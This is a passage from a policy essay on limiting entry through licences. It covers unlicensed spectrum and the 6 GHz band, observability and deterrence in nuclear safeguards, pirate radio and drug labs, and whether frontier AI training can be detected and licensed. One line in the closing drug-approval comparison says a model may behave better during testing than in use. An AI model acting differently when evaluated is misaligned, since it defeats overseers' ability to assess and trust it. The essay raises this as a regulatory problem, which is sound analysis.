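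In return, users must accept interference from others and must not cause *harmful interference* to licensed services. The FCC defines this as interference that endangers a safety service or "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" other radio communication. Users must switch off if the FCC tells them to.

NCR, a maker of cash registers, wanted to connect its machines without cables and helped to start work on a common standard for wireless networks. Engineers finished the first version in 1997, and the standard became Wi-Fi. The FCC's *Report and Order for NII devices* (1997) opened another 300 MHz near 5,000 MHz. Bluetooth, which began at the Swedish company Ericsson, hops among 79 channels near 2,450 MHz. Companies did not have to win a hearing or an auction to use the spectrum for either technology, but the 1985 decision took more than a decade to produce them.

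Companies already using an open band may still try to keep others out. The Technology Liberation Front, a blog that favours light regulation, describes device makers' resistance to LTE-U, a technology that would let mobile carriers use the 5 GHz band. Wi-Fi companies feared that it would crowd out their signals. The objectors could delay LTE-U, but they had no licence that allowed them to exclude it. The FCC approved the first LTE-U equipment in 2017, after the two industries had agreed on tests.

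### Whether open access brings more innovation

Under exclusive licences, an inventor with a new wireless product has to buy spectrum or persuade a licence holder to carry the product. The licence holder may refuse because the product competes with its own services, or because it doubts the product will sell. In an open band, the inventor can try the product without buying spectrum or getting a licence holder's consent. Most attempts will fail, but they do little harm to the band's other users.

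Benkler (2012), in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum*, examined whether companies had chosen licensed or unlicensed wireless technology in eight markets: mobile broadband, health care, smart electricity grids, inventory tracking, access control, mobile payments, fleet management and the resale of spectrum. He found that companies were adopting unlicensed technology even for critical tasks, in many cases more than licensed technology. This finding counters the claim that open bands are fit only for toys and garage doors. It is weaker evidence that open bands are the better use of spectrum, because companies pay nothing for them and might choose a frequency that would have been worth more to someone else.

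Opening a band does not guarantee that people will use it. *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* also examines four open bands that failed or attracted little use. Two of them were each reserved for a single purpose, one for medical monitors and the other for communication between vehicles. Such narrow rules shut out most inventors even when the law does not limit how many may enter.

In *The Case for Unlicensed Spectrum* (2011), Milgrom, Levin and Eilat argue that open bands have encouraged innovation and made licensed bands more useful. They also see serious flaws in proposals to let an auction decide how much spectrum stays open. For example, suppose a band is worth $1 billion to a mobile carrier and $2 billion to 100 million households, at $20 each. The households should win, but few will bid because each can use the band free if the others pay, and future inventors cannot bid at all.

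Milgrom and his co-authors add that setting spectrum aside need not reduce auction revenue. If carriers would pay $1 billion each for ten blocks but $1.2 billion each for nine, the government earns more by selling nine. Part of that gain, however, comes from making licences scarcer, which by itself does nothing for phone users. Google, which wanted more unlicensed spectrum, commissioned the study, according to TV Technology's *New report cites need for balance of unlicensed, licensed spectrum*.

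The best-known estimates of what open bands are worth also come from companies with an interest in the answer. The Benton Institute's *Unlicensed Spectrum* cites an electronics makers' trade group's estimate of $62 billion a year for the American economy, but concedes that it may be somewhat overstated. A 2021 study commissioned by the Wi-Fi Alliance, whose members make and sell the equipment, put Wi-Fi's worldwide value at $3.3 trillion a year. A regulator can't use either figure to work out what another 100 MHz would be worth, because that depends on how congested the existing bands are and on what people might invent with more room.

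### The case for exclusive licences

Hazlett (2004) calls unlicensed spectrum a tragedy of the commons, in which so many people hold rights to a resource that nobody can use it efficiently. If a company spends $1 billion on masts that use an open band and customers like the service, rivals can put up their own masts on the same frequencies and make the first company's signal worse. A company that foresees this will not build the masts. An exclusive licence protects the investment, and its holder gains by getting as much as possible out of the frequency.

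Mobile networks have attracted large investments. The American mobile industry's trade group, cited by the Free State Foundation, a think tank, counted $30 billion of investment in 2023 and 432,469 cell sites, 24 percent more than in 2018. No company has built a comparable national network on unlicensed frequencies alone. *The Case for Liberal Spectrum Licenses* responds to the argument from Wi-Fi's popularity by arguing that sharing technology has not made spectrum less scarce.

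The Consumer Federation of America claims that the unlicensed model has equalled or beaten exclusive licences on every measure, including device shipments and numbers of users. Hazlett's side is right that such counts don't measure value. A garage door opener and a phone each count as one device, although their owners would pay very different sums to keep them. Investment is also a poor measure of value, since it records what a network cost. It makes open bands look worse than they are because spending on them is scattered. If 100 million households each spend $100 on a router, their $10 billion investment doesn't appear in any carrier's accounts.

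Licensed and unlicensed bands are hard to compare because they suit different jobs. A mobile mast serves people kilometres away, so someone else's transmitter could spoil its signal for thousands of customers. A Wi-Fi router serves one home, and the walls that weaken its signal also protect the neighbours from interference. Wi-Fi also needs a broadband line, which took investment too. Most phones use both kinds of band, and carriers save money when customers switch to Wi-Fi indoors. The success of Wi-Fi therefore doesn't show whether mobile networks need licences, or vice versa. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that even Coase's reasoning supports a mixture of the two, though he is famous for advocating property rights.

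### Opening the 6 GHz band

In April 2020 the FCC opened 1,200 MHz of spectrum, from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz, to unlicensed devices. Utilities, railways, phone companies and emergency services already ran nearly 100,000 licensed microwave links in the band, each a narrow beam from one tower to another. The FCC kept these licences in force and set different rules for different classes of unlicensed device. The table includes two device classes that the FCC added later.

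| Device | First allowed | Most power per MHz (milliwatts) | Most total power (watts) | Main protection for licensed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low power | 2023 | 0.3 | 0.025 | Weak signal |
| Low-power indoor router | 2020 | 3 | 1 | Walls, and listening before transmitting |
| Geofenced device | 2026 | 13 | 0.25 | Stays off certain frequencies near microwave receivers |
| Standard-power router | 2020 | 200 | 4 | A database assigns it frequencies |

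Standard-power routers, which may work outdoors, must get authorisation from a database. According to the Federal Register, each router determines its own location and sends it to the database with the height of its antenna. The database calculates which frequencies would interfere with nearby microwave links and returns a list of the others, with a maximum power for each. The router must repeat this check every day in case a new link has been licensed, so in effect it gets a free, automatic licence that lasts a day.

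Indoor routers do not query the database, so the FCC banned batteries, weatherproofing and detachable antennas to discourage outdoor use. An owner can still use one on a balcony, but it will need a power cable and rain may damage it.

AT&T, electric utilities, broadcasters and a group representing emergency services sued, arguing that some harmful interference was bound to occur. The appeals court upheld nearly all of the order in *AT&T Services, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2021). Tatel wrote in the court's opinion that the FCC had promised only to make the risk insignificant, and that it could act against any device that caused harmful interference.

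The main evidence was a simulation by CableLabs, a research body for cable companies, which supply many of the country's Wi-Fi routers. It placed about 800,000 simulated routers around a microwave tower in New York and repeated this 1,500 times. None of the 1.2 billion routers caused harmful interference. The challengers reasonably objected that 1,500 snapshots were too few. By a standard statistical rule, finding no interference in 1,500 independent snapshots is compatible with interference up to 0.2 percent of the time, or about three minutes a day. Operators of emergency links often aim for no more than five minutes of failure a year. The result is more reassuring if all the simulated signals were far below the harmful level, but the count alone doesn't show whether they were.

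### The contest over 6 GHz in 2025 and 2026

In *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026), adopted in January, the FCC allowed a new class of portable device to transmit at up to 0.25 watts. It had originally proposed 0.025 watts, but Apple, Broadcom and others asked for five times as much, and Apple and Meta later asked for ten times as much. The FCC reasoned that the areas where a device must avoid a frequency would grow with the device's power, so the microwave links would be just as safe. It also accepted that manufacturers would not invest in the necessary technology for a small increase.

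In one simulation by the device makers, which covered 97,888 microwave links, an outdoor device had less than a six-in-a-million chance of exceeding a cautious interference threshold. The simulation assumed half the power the FCC eventually allowed, but it didn't keep devices out of any areas. AT&T complained that nobody had tested the simulations, and utilities asked the FCC to wait for experience with the devices already on sale. The FCC's reasoning about distance is sound if the geofencing works, but waiting would have been an easy way to check. The episode also shows that industry pressure can loosen a technical limit, much as it can loosen a limit on entry.

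Europe has been debating whether Wi-Fi should have the upper part of the band. Mobile carriers want it for future networks. Their trade group, the GSMA, says in *Mobile ecosystem ready to maximise use of 6 GHz* that countries with more than 80 percent of the world's population support mobile use there. In November 2025 the European Union's spectrum advisers recommended giving mobile carriers 540 MHz and leaving the other 160 MHz undecided until a world radio conference in 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Europe sets out its spectrum roadmap for 6G*.

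Britain divided the band at the same point. In July 2026, after its consultation *Expanding access to the 6 GHz band for commercial mobile and Wi-Fi* (2025), the regulator Ofcom gave Wi-Fi priority in 160 MHz and mobile priority in 540 MHz. Wi-Fi may also use the mobile portion, but only if a database controls its access. In November, Ofcom's *Expanding access to the 6 GHz band* (2026) set out 88 densely used areas for mobile licences, where some service could start in 2030. Ofcom is also starting to revoke 156 microwave links that obstruct mobile use.

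Opening a band to ordinary Wi-Fi is hard to reverse because a government can't easily recall millions of routers from people's homes, whereas it can revoke 156 licences. Ofcom's database makes the decision easier to reverse, because it can move routers off a frequency when a mobile network arrives.

So far, Wi-Fi has used the band more than mobile networks have. Bubley (2026), in *New research shows 6GHz Wi-Fi is growing fast*, reports rapid growth in the United States and slower adoption in Europe, while mobile use has barely begun. The GSMA argues that old equipment, not a shortage of spectrum, holds Wi-Fi back, though Fellah (2026), in *Upper 6 GHz*, points out that the GSMA's city-wide data leave questions about apartment buildings unanswered. Europe's slow adoption is weak evidence of low demand, because people have less reason to buy a new router if it can't use much of the band. American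 carriers are getting exclusive spectrum elsewhere. The FCC (2026) plans to auction 160 MHz just below 4.2 GHz by July 2027.

### When one transmitter can do widespread harm

Open entry works for Wi-Fi because the harm from each device is small, local and limited by its design. A faulty router may disrupt a neighbour's video call, but the interference ends when someone unplugs it. The FCC doesn't have to know who owns the router or whether that person is competent. But the design must keep the router within the technical limits when ordinary people use it. In 2016 the router maker TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case because users could make some of its routers exceed the permitted power by changing a setting.

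A satellite dish that transmits to orbit does not meet this condition. In April 1986 John MacDougall, who worked for a satellite company in Florida, pointed a powerful dish at the satellite carrying the film channel HBO and replaced the film with a complaint about HBO's prices. Viewers across the eastern United States saw his message for more than four minutes. A power limit low enough to prevent this would have made the dish useless, since its signal had to reach a satellite 36,000 kilometres away. Licensing did not stop MacDougall either, because his employer ran the dish lawfully, but it meant that relatively few people had access to such equipment.

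Local interference can also have distant consequences. When the FCC opened the 6 GHz band, power companies warned that interference with their microwave links could make the grid less reliable, according to S&P Global's *Against power sector's advice, FCC opens utilities' wireless airwaves to unlicensed use* (2020). A router that blocks one link disturbs a single receiver, but that receiver may help control a city's electricity. The safety of open entry in that band depends partly on whether the utility has a second way to send its signals.

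Small harms can also add up. Satellites receive signals in the 6 GHz band, and one satellite can pick up routers across a continent. If each router contributed a billionth of the harmful amount, a billion routers together would cause harm. The regulator sets the power of each router but not how many people buy one, so it needs a wide margin. To reduce this combined interference, the FCC limits the signals that outdoor routers can send towards satellites.

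For home satellite internet, the FCC combines the two systems. Anyone can buy a dish, but only a licensed company can operate the network. The company's one licence covers millions of customers' dishes, and its network controls when and how each dish transmits.

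## Observability: whether a regulator can see unlicensed activity

When the law requires a licence for an activity, the regulator has to find those who operate without one. *Observability* is how reliably and cheaply the regulator can detect unlicensed activity. If observability is low, a limit on entry restrains only the companies that choose to comply.

A regulator that can inspect licence holders may still be unable to see unlicensed activity. The NRC has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but they would learn nothing about a secret reactor elsewhere. Detecting an act also doesn't reveal who did it or guarantee a serious punishment. When John MacDougall interrupted HBO in 1986, viewers noticed immediately, but prosecutors took nearly three months to charge him, and he received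 a $5,000 fine and a year's probation.

### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 as a choice between expected gains and expected costs. Let *G* be what someone gains by operating without a licence, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability of having to pay it. Breaking the rule does not pay if

*pF* > *G*.

Suppose two unlicensed businesses each stand to gain $10 million, and the fine for operating without a licence is $20 million. One needs a large factory beside a main road, and the other fits in a back room.

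| | Factory | Back room |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from operating without a licence | $10 million | $10 million |
| Penalty | $20 million | $20 million |
| Probability of paying it | 80% | 2% |
| Expected penalty | $16 million | $0.4 million |
| Penalty needed to cancel the gain | $12.5 million | $500 million |

The fine deters the owner of a factory but not the owner of a back-room operation. Parliament could raise it to more than $500 million, but an owner with only $30 million can't lose more than that, so the probability of being caught would have to exceed one in three to deter them. Prison can deter people who have little money, though the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of capture deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

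The probability *p* combines several steps. If a regulator detects 90 percent of offences, identifies the offender in 80 percent of those cases, and collects the fine in 10 percent of the cases it solves, *p* is only about 7 percent. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 8 percent. The formula also assumes that offenders weigh the penalty against the gain, and it ignores timing. A penalty imposed after the harm can't undo the damage, though it may deter the next offender.

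### Reactors and uranium enrichment

A company could hardly run an unlicensed power reactor in the United States without the NRC finding out, because a reactor takes years to build, gives off a lot of heat, and usually needs fuel that few companies make.

Governments are harder to police. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept *safeguards*, checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The basic method is accounting. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of material, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. Inspectors measure the stock and investigate any shortfall. Because measurements are never exact, inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

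Accounting works for material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, a process that can produce material for reactor fuel or bombs. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared sites throughout. In response, it introduced a model agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access and more information in countries that accept it. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and in 2003 Iran admitted that it had already enriched small amounts of uranium at an undeclared workshop in Tehran.

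Even when a plant has been declared, inspectors may be unable to see it. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

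Enforcement may also have reduced what inspectors can see. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging enrichment plants there. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since the attacks. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, still dates from the day the attacks began. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

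### Pirate radio

The signal that carries an unlicensed radio station to listeners also reveals it to the regulator. FCC staff can trace the signal to its source with direction-finding vehicles. Yet pirate stations persist, because finding them doesn't by itself shut them down.

Congress tried to raise the expected penalty with the PIRATE Act of 2020, which allowed fines of up to $100,000 for a single violation and $2 million in total. The act also required sweeps of the five markets with the most pirate stations. It provided no money, although the FCC and the Congressional Budget Office both estimated the cost at $11 million, according to the FCC (2022). The sweeps began only in late 2022.

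According to the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency confirmed six fines totalling about $3.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year, two-thirds of which was a single fine against a Florida broadcaster. It proposed ten more fines and settled with three operators, who agreed to pay only $26,000 between them but will owe another $969,440 if they break the terms. This is a sensible deterrent because the FCC already knows who they are and where to listen.

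Other operators don't pay their fines. Jacobson's *'Poderosa' Punch* (2026) reports that a man in Waterbury, Connecticut, ignored a proposed $40,000 fine for about 18 months before the FCC confirmed it in July 2026. Radio Ink's *FCC Affirms $60K in Pirate Radio Fines in the Northeast* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether the FCC will collect from three more offenders. Radio Ink's *FCC Pirate Radio Fines Face New Test After SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reports that a Supreme Court ruling has also limited the agency's power to fine.

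The PIRATE Act also lets the FCC penalise landlords who knowingly allow a pirate station on their property. The agency sent 28 warnings to owners and managers in the 2025 fiscal year. *FCC Targets New York City Landlords Over 105.5 FM Signal* (Langan, 2026) reports another in November 2026, to a couple who own a Brooklyn apartment complex. A landlord is easier to identify than a broadcaster and owns a building, so the threat of a fine is more credible. But the FCC says that pirate stations often stop broadcasting for a while and then return, so it has to keep checking.

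### Banks that need customers

Unlicensed banking tends to be easier for regulators to see when it is more dangerous. An unlicensed bank must persuade strangers to hand over their savings, and officials can see its advertisements too. A small lending circle among friends may escape notice, but it can't do much harm to the financial system.

Albania's pyramid schemes of the mid-1990s show that a government can see an activity and still fail to stop it. The companies took deposits openly and paid early savers with later savers' money. About two-thirds of the population put money in, and the companies' debts reached almost half the country's annual output. The government must have known about the schemes, but it did not stop them before they began to collapse in late 1996. Riots followed, and about 2,000 people died in the violence of 1997.

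Observability is also no help when a competitor lawfully does without the licence, as money-market funds did.

### Drug laboratories

Makers of illicit fentanyl are much harder to find. The DEA considers two milligrams potentially lethal, so a kilogram contains half a million such doses. A laboratory that makes a few kilograms doesn't need a large building. Most of the fentanyl sold illegally in the United States comes from Mexico, where the DEA can't inspect a site without the Mexican government's consent.

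Officials can see illegal drugs and the harm they cause much better than they can see the producers. American deaths involving fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to about 74,000 in 2022, before falling substantially. Police and customs officers seize large quantities of fentanyl, but a seizure often leads them to a courier rather than the laboratory.

The DEA's production quotas bind only lawful makers, and restricting lawful drugs can bring illegal sellers more customers. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, made its pills harder to abuse. Heroin deaths then rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. This was a product change rather than a quota, but it shows that some users will switch to illegal drugs when a lawful source becomes less useful to them.

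### What outsiders can see of AI training

Training a frontier AI model is currently more like running a reactor than a drug laboratory in how easily a regulator could detect it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, argued that computing power, or *compute*, was a promising target for regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the chips. Algorithms and data have no comparable physical presence.

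The chip supply is still highly concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A government with these companies' records could track new chips from the factory.

Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The group could trace 15.7 million (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to ordinary businesses, and a government with the power to demand sales records could trace more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that owners declare their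 chip clusters and that officials compare the declarations with sales records. This method is much like nuclear accounting, and it too would miss anything that never appeared in the records.

Large data centres are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it finds them using news reports, building permits and satellite images. The group looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied. But the method gave an impossibly high figure for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin until the researchers realised they had misidentified the cooling system.

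By December 2026 Epoch AI had catalogued 99 sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 MW of computing equipment, with the capacity of nearly 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from satellite images and other evidence. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Governments can presumably see more, since they have intelligence agencies and can demand documents.

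Smaller sites are less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a test in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, a very small sample. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a lot of power around the clock.

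Ten thousand H100s, each achieving 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which ControlAI would require a licence. The requirement would therefore cover sites near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The largest site has nearly 150 times that many H100-equivalents, so a rule covering only the largest training runs would be much easier to enforce.

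### From a building to a training run

A regulator can't tell what a data centre is doing just by seeing it. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and Epoch AI often can't tell who is renting them. Cloud companies know more, because they have to bill each account for the number of chips it uses and for how long. But an account name may not identify the real customer, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like banks' identity checks.

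Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the regulator's task into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. They propose six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

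The methods that depend on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods could eventually provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round them until engineers have solved several open problems. Whistleblowers may be particularly useful against companies, because a frontier training run needs many skilled staff. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

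AI research is much harder to observe than large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Researchers often need bigger experiments to test whether an idea works at scale, which would make some of their work easier to detect. Even so, a licence for large training runs looks far easier to enforce than one for research.

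American regulators would also need legal authority to collect much of this information. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a thorough system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation, though parts of it might be possible under existing laws.

### Why training may become harder to see

Training is becoming more efficient, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of two to six each year. The table applies this estimate to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the type of chip and the training time stay the same.

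| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| By a factor of 3 | 33,000 | 3,700 |
| By a factor of 6 | 17,000 | 460 |

At the slowest rate, satellites could still see the site after three years, but at the other two they probably couldn't. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as a factor of 60. That rate probably can't last, because after three years less than one chip would be enough.

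Another reason the table may exaggerate the problem is that efficiency may have improved more slowly for developers with few chips than the usual estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones.

Frontier training is not becoming harder to see. The most compute-intensive training runs have been growing by a factor of about five each year, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A regulator could therefore keep track of whoever is building the most capable model while missing developers who can build one as capable as last year's best. This matters if the danger comes from reaching a particular level of capability rather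 than from being ahead of everyone else. The regulator would then have to lower its compute threshold as training became more efficient, and each reduction would bring in smaller and less visible sites.

A finished model is also much harder to control than the training that produced it. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its owner can copy it, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors who find an unlicensed reactor can shut it down and account for its fuel. If they find an unlicensed model after training, they can seize the data centre, but they would have to watch far smaller clusters to be sure that nobody was still using a copy.

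## Which features carry over to AI

The table compares the four regimes by the features that can limit entry, and shows where a feature kept entry low and where it weakened. The last column covers companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

| Feature | Nuclear reactors | Banks | Radio spectrum | Controlled drugs | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
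| Number fixed in law | No | No, but a need test kept entry low until officials relaxed it | Two cellular licences per area, then a cap; both eroded | Congress required a limit but set no figure; eroded into discretion | No |
| Control of a necessary input | Little used | Deposit insurance; kept entry low | Frequencies; kept entry low | Quotas for active ingredients; kept newcomers small | Partly, through chips |
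| Cost of compliance | High; helped to keep entry low, now falling | Moderate; effect disputed | Low for approved devices | Moderate; minor effect | Small so far beside the cost of chips |
| Observability | High | High | High, but fines often go unpaid | Low for illegal laboratories; eroded the limit | High for the largest training runs, low for copies |
| Treaty backing | Against weapons, not against new power companies | None | Coordinates frequencies between countries | Yes; helped to keep quotas in place | None that limits training |
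| Substitutes outside the licence | Coal and gas plants; took customers | Money-market funds; eroded the limit | Cable and internet video; eroded the limit | Illegal fentanyl; eroded the limit | Open-weight models |

Limits on entry have worked best where regulators controlled an input that entrants needed. Broadcasters without a frequency stayed off the air, and founders who couldn't get deposit insurance rarely opened a bank. Substitutes weakened the limits most, because customers could go to suppliers that the licence didn't cover.

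American rules on AI set conditions for developers but don't limit how many there may be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 doesn't limit the number of developers either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and another company could enter the market without anyone's permission.

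Stricter proposals in Congress would also set entry standards. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing other advanced development until a new agency had a process for reviewing models.

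The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Democrats have since won a majority, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill, and President Trump has resisted more oversight.

### The argument in five premises

A licence meant to keep the number of frontier developers small would therefore go further than any of these rules. The argument for one needs five premises:

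1. The law can define the licensed activity in a way that lasts.
2. A regulator can see who is carrying it out.
3. The government can withhold something that every developer needs.
4. No close substitute lies outside the licence.
5. Developers protected from competition would spend their rents on safety.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. An entry standard does not need the premise about rents, because it compels developers to take precautions whether or not they want to. Some premises can also support each other. For example, a regulator that controlled every advanced chip would need fewer inspectors to find secret training runs.

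Most of the writing that tests these premises against older regimes is at least two years old. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in 2023. Gregory Smith argued for licensing in the legal publication Lawfare in January 2024, and Tom Wheeler replied to similar proposals in a piece for Brookings that February. Carpenter and Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether the government could approve AI models as the FDA approves medicines.

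Smith expected the Commerce Department to identify developers through reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order required. Carpenter and Ezell also cited the order's reporting rules. AGORA now lists the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct, so a new licensing agency would need another source of information.

### A definition that lasts

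Congress has been able to rely on the same basic ideas of a reactor and a bank deposit for decades. Numerical thresholds, such as the FCC's spectrum cap, have become outdated faster.

A threshold based on computing power would also go out of date. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Its developer would escape both the Senate bill's threshold and the lower one of 10^25 that ControlAI proposed. The Senate programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force legislators to reconsider the threshold. But at the same rate, the compute requirement would by then have fallen by a factor of more than 2,000.

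Officials could adjust the threshold instead. The head of the new agency in the Sanders–Casar bill would have full authority to define "advanced" AI and to revise that definition as the technology improved, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). This would keep the definition current, but its strictness would depend on who held the office, as the strictness of bank chartering has.

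*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis, concluded that courts would probably allow the government to require approval before a developer trains or releases a model. In their view, the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. They thought agencies would need a new act of Congress. They also worried that administrative procedure might be too slow for AI; an agency that took a year to revise its threshold would always be using an outdated one.

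It is also hard to say what counts as one model. A drug regulator approves a molecule, which is the same in every pill, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and customers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or by connecting it to software that lets it do more. Requiring a new licence for every change would bring the agency an enormous number of applications, but requiring none would mean a developer could get approval for a harmless version and alter it later.

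The NRC partly avoids this problem by certifying reactor designs, but a utility can't secretly turn one design into another over a weekend.

Rules based on what an AI system can do, rather than how much compute it took, can be hard to interpret. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Developers and officials could argue at length over what "easily" and "broad" mean. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar objection to proposals to pause AI systems that improve themselves. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count, and whether it would matter if the agent also ran the experiments and picked the best results. Lorica is generally wary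 of new regulation, but a regulator would still have to answer these questions before it could fine anyone.

So the first premise is only partly true. "The largest training runs" is a workable definition for now, but somebody has to keep updating it, and the licence's strictness would depend on that person.

### Seeing the activity and judging the risk

A regulator could find today's largest training runs fairly easily, but not small runs or copies of finished models. Carpenter and Ezell see the ease of finding large runs as one of the better fits between AI and drug-style approval. Another is that few companies can afford to train a frontier model. They suggest that approval may be practical only in an industry with a manageable number of firms.

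That suggestion supports a limit on entry whether or not protected firms are more careful. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and regulators collect hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each large banking company every quarter. A new AI agency could not approach that level of scrutiny for 50 developers, but it might for five. However, the cost of training already keeps the number of developers small, so for now a legal limit would make little difference to the inspectors' work.

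A regulator that finds a training run still doesn't know whether the resulting model is dangerous, and here the comparison with drugs is much weaker. Drug regulators know that a new medicine may damage the liver, know how to test for it, and can estimate how often it happens from large trials. Nobody has a list of frontier AI's possible harms that are understood this well. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to look for problems that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

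Even drug companies don't finish all the tests regulators ask for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. In 1906 Congress let the government remove unsafe medicines only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their medicines worked until 1962. Regulators and scientists learned how to test drugs during those decades, and they might learn similar lessons from lighter AI rules. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, there may be no chance to learn from it.

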